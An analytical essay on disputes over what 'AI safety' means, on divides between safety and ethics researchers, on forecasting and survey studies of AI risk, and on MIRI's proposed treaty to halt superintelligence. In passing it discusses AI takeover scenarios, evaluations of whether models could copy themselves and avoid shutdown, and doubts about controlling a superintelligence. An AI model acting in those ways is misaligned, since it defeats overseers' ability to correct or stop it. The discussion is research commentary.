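Government institutes, company teams and conferences use the phrase "AI safety", so its meaning affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Albergotti (2024) described a dispute over that meaning in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor. Yudkowsky told him that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from that of getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because the risks are different and it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that AI safety had always covered a mixture of issues and that some people now wanted to narrow it.

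### Who changed the meaning?

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who work on AI bias are scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they try to broaden the meaning of any term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work.

Nelson tells the history the other way round. She says academics first worked out what safe algorithms would require, and "trust and safety" teams at technology companies built on this work. Then, in autumn 2023, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute that tried to restrict the subject to technical problems with future systems. At about the same time, the US vice-president gave a speech that kept to the broad meaning, citing examples such as young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers.

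David Krueger's account in *Alignment and Safety, part one* fits neither story. Krueger belongs to the community that worries about extinction, and he thinks that community broadened the term. Around 2015, he writes, its members adopted "AI safety" and included problems such as self-driving car crashes because this made their main concern look more respectable. This partly worked, but they later had to popularise "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. When Krueger became a founding research director at the British institute, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

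Krueger is relying on memory, and he presents the motive as his own interpretation. But he is blaming his own side, which makes him more believable, and a well-known 2016 paper supports him. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei, defined the subject by "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, and its definition did not mention extinction. So hostile researchers who study bias can't have started the broadening, though they may have continued it.

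Nelson's account also has problems. Krueger recalls AI ethics as an almost entirely separate field at the time, and Torres, who has no sympathy for AI safety, also traces it to the study of existential risk. The British institute was also broader than she suggests. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes a government description of the institute's work that lists biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

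So a small group worried about catastrophe probably used the phrase first, then broadened its meaning for tactical reasons. That explains why both sides feel the phrase was taken from them, but it doesn't determine what the phrase should mean now.

### Three definitions and four cases

The definition of "AI safety" determines which of these four cases the term covers. A bank's AI model refuses loans to Black applicants more often than to white applicants with the same finances. A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen. An AI system takes over the world.

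The narrowest definition of AI safety is preventing human extinction, which is how MIRI describes its own concern. This definition excludes the loan model and the chatbot, and includes the pathogen only if the pathogen could kill everyone. Read literally, it also excludes a takeover that leaves survivors.

Many people who use "AI safety" in a narrow sense mean preventing any very large disaster. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Catastrophic Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), and find it in how several safety organisations describe themselves. It would cover both a pathogen that killed ten million people and an AI takeover that killed nobody.

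The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a much broader definition. They say a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. All four cases qualify. The definition still excludes some research, because people can study AI for reasons other than preventing harm. For example, making the loan model less biased would count as safety work, but asking whether a bank has the right to let a machine decide at all might not. Designing AI that gives citizens new forms of political representation would not count.

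Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, use a definition of safety that engineers had long before anyone argued about superintelligence. It comes from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and electrical equipment. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Since nobody can remove all risk, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable for a particular use. The relevant harms are mainly physical, though severe psychological injuries are included, so an unjustly biased loan model would not count as unsafe.

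Fearnley and Habli use this definition to measure how far the meaning of "safety" has shifted, though they do not argue that everyone should return to it. They call the shift "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to include behaviour in new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has crept vertically to include users' moods and emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include both systemic injustice and existential risk. Nelson's and Yudkowsky's uses of the word are therefore both recent extensions of the engineering one.

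Extinction is an odd addition to a definition that already covers human health, since killing everyone would be the worst possible harm to health. Fearnley and Habli's reason for adding it is that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, though it is a good one for adding disempowerment, because people might lose control of their future and remain in excellent health.

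| | Preventing extinction | Preventing any harm from AI | Safety as engineers define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan model | Out | In | Out |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Out | In | In, if it could cause death, injury or severe psychological damage |
| AI-aided pathogen | In only if it could kill everyone | In | In, though engineers have usually treated deliberate attacks as a matter of security |
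| Takeover | In only if everyone would die | In | In if people would die; doubtful if they would only lose control |

Some people define AI safety by engineers' methods instead of by the harms researchers study. In the version Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, safety research means identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and recommending ways to reduce them. An engineer's audit of the loan model could then count. But this definition would exclude proposals to license powerful models and much of the work behind the extinction argument, including theoretical reasoning about why AI systems might seek power and Carlsmith's attempt to estimate the risk. The definition is too narrow because it leaves out most of the field's founding ideas.

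### What a broad or narrow definition costs

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two main arguments for the broad definition. One is that the same research often helps with both small and large harms. A language model can write hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. Under the Catastrophic Conception, work on existing models counts as safety research only if the researchers claim that its lessons will carry over to dangerous future models. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments, and only the team that made this claim would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping.

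They also argue from results, comparing a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. The first should prevent more harm because it can choose from more projects. Work on catastrophes would still come first there if it had the most merit, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

But Harding and Kirk-Giannini designed their first community to be ideal. A definition determines which projects are eligible for a grant, but funders may still rank them badly. They also point out that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on existing systems. A fund for "AI safety", broadly defined, might therefore give nine out of ten grants to measurable problems with current chatbots, even if the neglected work on future systems would have prevented more harm. Yudkowsky has good reason to worry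 about this, whether or not anyone is trying to shut down his project.

Albergotti also favours a narrow meaning, though he thinks existing AI is only automation. He compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He argues that the agency would be overwhelmed if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, check every product and cut carbon emissions.

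This is a good argument for dividing up the work. The United States already has a separate agency for discrimination at work, and nobody takes that to mean discrimination is unimportant. But the comparison is less helpful when one product causes several kinds of harm. The same general-purpose model might assess loan applications, talk to lonely teenagers and answer questions about viruses. Separate agencies would then inspect the same system, and a change that satisfied one might create a problem for another.

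A broad meaning also has political drawbacks. In early 2024, Google's Gemini caused an uproar by depicting America's founding fathers as Black. Afterwards, someone who had attended a meeting of a committee that advises the White House told Albergotti that "AI safety" might become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI", which could make it harder to get support for uncontroversial work such as preventing bioweapons. Krueger says something like this later happened, with the Trump administration and technology interests using the association with wokeness to dismiss widely shared fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some organisations switched to "AI security", which is now part of the British institute's name. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked, and he notes that later studies found models biased against conservatives, so bias need not concern only one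 party.

Companies can exploit either meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk solemnly about future catastrophes while resisting regulation of what it sells today. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite worry, that if safety includes every desirable property, a company can present a merely more capable model as safer. Critics call both practices "safetywashing".

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested to Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". Engineers have a more formal way of being specific, called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If a bank says only that its loan model is "safe", a rejected applicant learns almost nothing. In a safety case, the bank would have to state which harms it had considered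 and why it found the remaining risk acceptable. Fearnley and Habli think the broader meaning of safety could improve safety cases by forcing developers to explain which harms they have in mind.

Yudkowsky can use a separate name for his concern while Nelson keeps using "AI safety". Oncology has its own name but is still part of medicine, and cancer doctors share scanners and journals with other doctors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object if the name came with a separate discipline, since they say their argument applies to any field that deals only with existential risk, whatever its label. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Someone could accept all these proposals about how people should work together and still find "notkilleveryoneism" a useful word.

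### Safety without doom

Pinker wants to keep AI safety but drop the concern with extinction. The subtitle of his November essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", and that of his September letter to Alexander calls the dangers of AI real but suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *Enlightenment Now* he had treated AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting to make it safer. On this view, safety is part of ordinary engineering, and a company can stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm without a theory of human extinction.

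The standard reply is that ordinary engineering depends on learning from failures that people survive. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, engineers studied the failure and designed later suspension bridges differently. Yudkowsky argues that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to study it.

This reply is too simple, because engineers with a good theory of how a system can fail rely less on learning from disasters. Fearnley and Habli describe how the nuclear industry built its safety rules around well-defined physical processes, with clear thresholds for failure and well-understood causes. But they also describe modern AI systems as often unpredictable and largely opaque. A stronger reply is that the builders of a superintelligence would have neither a survivable failure to learn from nor a good theory of how their system might fail.

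Pinker could answer that weaker systems will supply the experience. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did learn a lot from the break-ins of 2026, which killed no one. But Yudkowsky and Barnett and colleagues disagree about whether such lessons would still hold for a system able to defeat its makers, and calling the work "engineering" doesn't settle that disagreement.

The engineers' definition also makes it hard to exclude extinction from AI safety. Since risk combines likelihood and severity, an aircraft designer who hears that a fault could destroy the plane has to estimate how likely that is before calling the plane safe. Pinker can leave extinction out of AI safety because he considers most of the scenarios preposterous, but an engineer who put the chance at 10 per cent, as many AI researchers do, would have to treat it as the most important safety problem. Deciding whether extinction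 belongs in AI safety therefore requires arguing about how likely it is.

### Two research communities

Two studies have tried to measure how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. One of them, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to filter the results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

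Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that these totals could have been different if they had divided the two fields another way.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety specialists or two ethics specialists. If specialists had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of collaborations would have been within the same field.

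That is a wide gap, but it is between specialists. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety, ethics and both together are consistent with one another if the two researchers excluded every collaboration involving an author with a mixed record. Such authors made up 51 per cent of the group. Some may have been classed as mixed because of a stray keyword, but there are too many researchers in the middle to ignore.

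Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile because it relies on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network and has little to do with the disagreement between the two fields. There is clearer evidence of separation in the share of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, which was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

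A study of co-authors would miss what people learn from the work of strangers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked at what papers discuss, comparing 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers drawn from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

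Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, they put 72 under "compartmentalized coexistence", in which each side acknowledges the other but keeps to its own agenda. They put 59 under "critical bridging", or looking for common problems without hiding disagreements, and 32 under "radical confrontation", or trying to discredit the other side. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers.

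The figure of 95.4 per cent is weak evidence of hostility, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score merely for never mentioning the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but someone who writes about errors in a medical scanner may have no reason to bring up superintelligence. The small number of confrontational papers is more informative, because it suggests that the public feud takes up very little of either field's research.

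Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. But both groups worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. Both may also need tools that show how a model reached its answer. These would help a rejected loan applicant learn what the bank's model based its decision on, and help a safety tester check whether a model's statements about how it will behave are true.

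Roytburg and Miller want the fields to merge much of their work, with joint conference sessions and shared tests. To pass one such test, a model would have to both resist users who try to bypass its safeguards and treat different social groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend working together on shared problems, but they doubt that merging the communities or their philosophies would always be possible or even desirable. They think separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken.

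## Why do informed people still disagree about the risk?

Some people who have studied AI risk closely put the chance of catastrophe this century at 20 per cent or more, while others who know the same arguments put it near one in a thousand. Several research teams have studied why, and found that the two sides mostly understand each other and disagree more about what AI will lead to than about what it is like now.

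### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people. The worried group consisted of specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and two specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

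The researchers defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than most people in the field do. Their definition covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left a billion people comfortable but powerless would not have counted.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
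|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group persuaded the other. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. This resistance to persuasion isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34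 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

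Some arithmetic explains why better questions are hard to find. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after a test, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities, and she would move to 22 per cent if they did and 2 per cent if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 2 per cent. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they will find the abilities, and he would move to 11 per cent if they did and 1 per cent if they didn't. The gap between them is 18 points now, and it will shrink to 11 points if the evaluators find the abilities or 1 point if they don't.

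A test can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's risk estimates only if they expect different results. If they agreed on the probability of each result, the gap would on average be at least as large after the test as before it. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so few short-term tests could narrow their disagreement about the risk.

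The table shows that both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

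They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics gave theoretical arguments little weight but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The break-ins of 2026 partly provided such demonstrations. But the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so a sceptic who wanted to see an AI seek power for its own purposes could reasonably remain unconvinced.

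The near-agreement about the next thousand years is less impressive than it looks, because that question covered much more than extinction, including a halving of the population and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The project also involved only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. We can learn a lot from the project about how these people reason, but not how common either view is among experts.

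### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some predictions from the earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

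This seems to favour the people who worry most, but the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and beliefs about long-term risk. Those questions also covered topics like the price of hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the result doesn't show whether people who were right about AI in particular also have better judgement about its dangers.

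By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster on a newer panel each gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

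A few weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

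How fast AI will improve is therefore an important source of disagreement, and one that should be resolved as people observe its progress. But it explains only part of the range of estimates. Experts who imagine very rapid progress still give about a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that most of humanity might survive, whereas MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent. To reach that number, someone who accepted MIRI's view of how capable AI will become would also have to accept its views on AI's goals and on human resistance.

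### Which premises divide the two sides

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares opponents who had never met, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks about the effects of AI into conclusions and premises, and a third model checked both versions against the text and combined them.

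The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and judgements of value. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated, and 76 per cent of the conclusions relied on at least one added premise. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

Koçak and her co-authors then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82 per cent of the pairs. In those pairs, the researchers looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

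| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The speakers talked most about present facts, but they disagreed about them much less than this focus would suggest. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or causes. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans, or that technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. Optimists most often replied that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved.

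Yann LeCun is not worried because he expects AI to improve gradually and new technology to produce countermeasures, as it has before. If an AI tried to manipulate people, for example, each person's own AI assistant could block it like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, by contrast thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, and he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of errors for a hundred years or more while it changed itself, with no second chance after a fatal error.

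Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure, and whether past experience with countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody survives. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they seem to require different levels of assurance. LeCun argues that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes in part that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. Both claims could be true, since people manage the risk of flying without a guarantee that no aircraft will crash.

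The boundaries between the categories are also blurry. The models classified Yampolskiy's statement that existential risks allow no second chance as a present fact, although in this debate it is more like a prediction about how an AI failure would unfold. If the models misclassified many such statements, the true share of disagreements about present facts would be lower than 19 per cent.

The models may have missed some conflicts of value, but they can evidently detect them. When the same researchers studied arguments about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements concerned values, such as whether comfort from a machine can be as good as comfort from a friend. The sample was too small to show that values were more important than their share of the conversation would suggest.

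The choice of pairs is a bigger limitation. Koçak and colleagues compared people who reached opposite conclusions about the same risk. They did not compare someone who would put extinction first with someone who would put surveillance first, and values are most likely to matter in that disagreement. A podcast whose guests are mainly scientists and executives may also include few people who argue about which risk should come first.

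### What surveys of AI researchers can support

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, which Alexander cites against the idea of a corporate plot. Over half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

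The question combines extinction with losing control of the future, so a researcher who expects AI to rule over a healthy human population could answer 50 per cent while thinking extinction almost impossible. The survey shows that many AI researchers take losing control seriously, but it doesn't show that most of them see a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the phrasing, so the later result of "over half" may not mean that opinion had changed much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for one of the 2023 questions. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could quote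 either figure accurately and leave readers with quite different impressions.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that in 2023 four versions of the question produced similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. But one version asked only about the next hundred years and got about the same answer as versions with no deadline. Many people may be choosing a round number to express "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The same respondents were also inconsistent about timing. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2116.

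A large survey can still be biased by who chooses to reply. Suppose one in six researchers invited to a survey respond, and 52 per cent of those put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have given a lower figure, to 92 per cent, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but collecting ten times as many replies at the same response rate would not narrow the range. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was clearly self-selected, and its median answer to a similar question was around 50 per cent before anybody had spoken.

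*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test the first by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group and surveying everyone a few months later.

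When surveys let researchers describe their worries in their own words, their concerns are mostly more immediate and social than extinction, according to the coder who read thousands of such answers for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings. Few homeowners might mention fire if asked what worried them about their house, yet many would still think it likely enough to justify buying insurance.

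These surveys are strong evidence that concern about extreme outcomes extends well beyond Yudkowsky's circle. They are much weaker evidence for any particular probability.

### Facts, evidence, values and words

Much of the dispute is about factual questions that researchers can eventually answer, such as how fast AI improves, whether training instils the intended goals and whether governments react to warnings. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those in universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The companies' staff may know things that outsiders don't, or they may overestimate their own work. Independent access to company data would help to settle which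 is true.

People who agree on every available fact can still disagree about how much evidence a claim needs. Such disagreements include the charge that the extinction argument is unfalsifiable and sceptics' distrust of long chains of reasoning. People can also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. An aircraft maker must show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers, whereas a prosecutor must show that a defendant is guilty. Someone who applies the aircraft standard to AI will want action on a risk that someone who applies the courtroom standard considers unproven.

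Ignorance makes this harder because a single probability can hide it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two and unknown markings on the other three. One side in six definitely has a star, but as many as four in six could have one. A cautious person might plan for the higher figure and a sceptic might quote the lower one, even though both know the same things about the die. CSET recommends giving both numbers.

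People with different values may disagree about what to do about a risk, and more accurate forecasts would not end these disagreements. They may disagree about how much the interests of unborn generations count, or whether a world run by kind machines would be a tragedy. Some also think a government should first fix the harms it is already causing, even if the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

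Finally, some disagreements are about words. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 project, largely agreed with the worried group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. Whether this person looked like a moderate or an alarmist in a survey might depend on which outcome it asked about. The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. The forum post *New paper* describes a study in which 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count, so readers can't compare these figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Rival definitions of "AI safety" cause the same confusion,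 but people can clear it up by stating which outcome they mean.

### Why the probability does not settle the priorities

People who assign the same probability to extinction from AI can still disagree. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both put the chance at 5 per cent, and both advise a government that can fund either a fix for faulty hospital software, which would save 2,000 lives, or alignment research.

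Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to fund research or hospitals. They agree about the danger but disagree about how much the research would reduce it. Anna thinks it would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that is 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected lives saved, so she chooses the research. Ben thinks the field has so few good ideas that the research would achieve only a thousandth as much, or 800 expected lives saved, so he chooses the hospitals.

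If Anna convinced Ben that her figure was right, he might still choose the hospitals. He could believe that a government has a stronger duty to patients its own software is injuring than to people it might save from someone else's AI. His objection would then be about values, and another study of alignment research wouldn't resolve it.

People with very different probabilities can also agree on policy. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' final median was 0.12 per cent and the worried group's was 20 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the catastrophe is extinction, and that a person at each median thinks a programme of independent tests would remove a hundredth of the risk. The programme would then save 96,000 expected lives by the sceptic's estimate (0.000012 × 8,000,000,000) and 16 million by the worried person's.

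If the programme costs $1 billion, that is about $10,400 per expected life saved by the sceptic's estimate and $63 by the worried person's. If each would pay up to $1 million per expected life saved, the sceptic would support the programme at any price up to $96 billion, and the worried person at any price up to $16 trillion. They would disagree about funding it only if the cost fell between those two amounts, even though the worried person thinks the danger is more than 150 times greater.

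One sceptic in the project similarly thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Three sentences that both sides use

"AI is dangerous" can mean that a future superintelligence might kill everyone, or that existing systems are already hurting people. Pointing out that chatbots still make silly mistakes doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because he is talking about machines that don't exist yet. A critic who worries about hospital software would hear it as agreement, because those mistakes are the danger. Pointing out that newer models make fewer errors may reassure the critic a little, but it would not reassure Yudkowsky, because greater competence is what alarms him.

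"We must make it safe" is just as ambiguous. For Yudkowsky it means finding a way for people to survive a superintelligence before anyone builds one. For many AI ethics researchers it includes giving people the power to challenge a system or refuse to have it used on them. A company might answer both by saying that its latest model follows instructions almost perfectly. But that doesn't help a warehouse worker if the instructions are to watch her every movement, and Yudkowsky doubts that obedience in a weak system will last in one that could overpower its makers.

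When doubters call the extinction argument speculation, they may mean that nobody has observed a superintelligence, or that particular steps in the argument have too little support. A notkilleveryoneist who replies that nobody could observe extinction and report on it afterwards answers only the demand for direct observation. Listing famous scientists who are worried doesn't support those steps either.

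Notkilleveryoneists make the same complaint about AI companies, whose plans for controlling a superintelligence also depend on methods that nobody has tried on one. A company that points to its polite chatbot doesn't answer the objection, which is about far more capable systems. In either case, a better answer would be to test one disputed step, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in their experiments on reward-seeking.

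## Do the two sides want different policies?

The two sides disagree most about whether governments should stop companies from building more capable AI. MIRI wants an international halt that could last for decades, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting who may build AI would leave society more vulnerable. They agree on many smaller measures, and some people who consider superintelligence a fantasy still want governments to restrain the companies pursuing it.

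### A halt that governments enforce

MIRI's governance researchers have drafted the treaty they want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their case doesn't rely on MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

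The treaty would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

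Inspectors can enforce the limit only if they know where the chips are. Governments would trace existing chips and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks, but would need years to evade the main ban.

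Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and people could eventually build dangerous AI on home computers. Scher and colleagues believe that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor the research through interviews and whistleblowers.

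Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then unspecified "other means" of disrupting their projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and give governments powers they could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Resilience, liability and rules for each use

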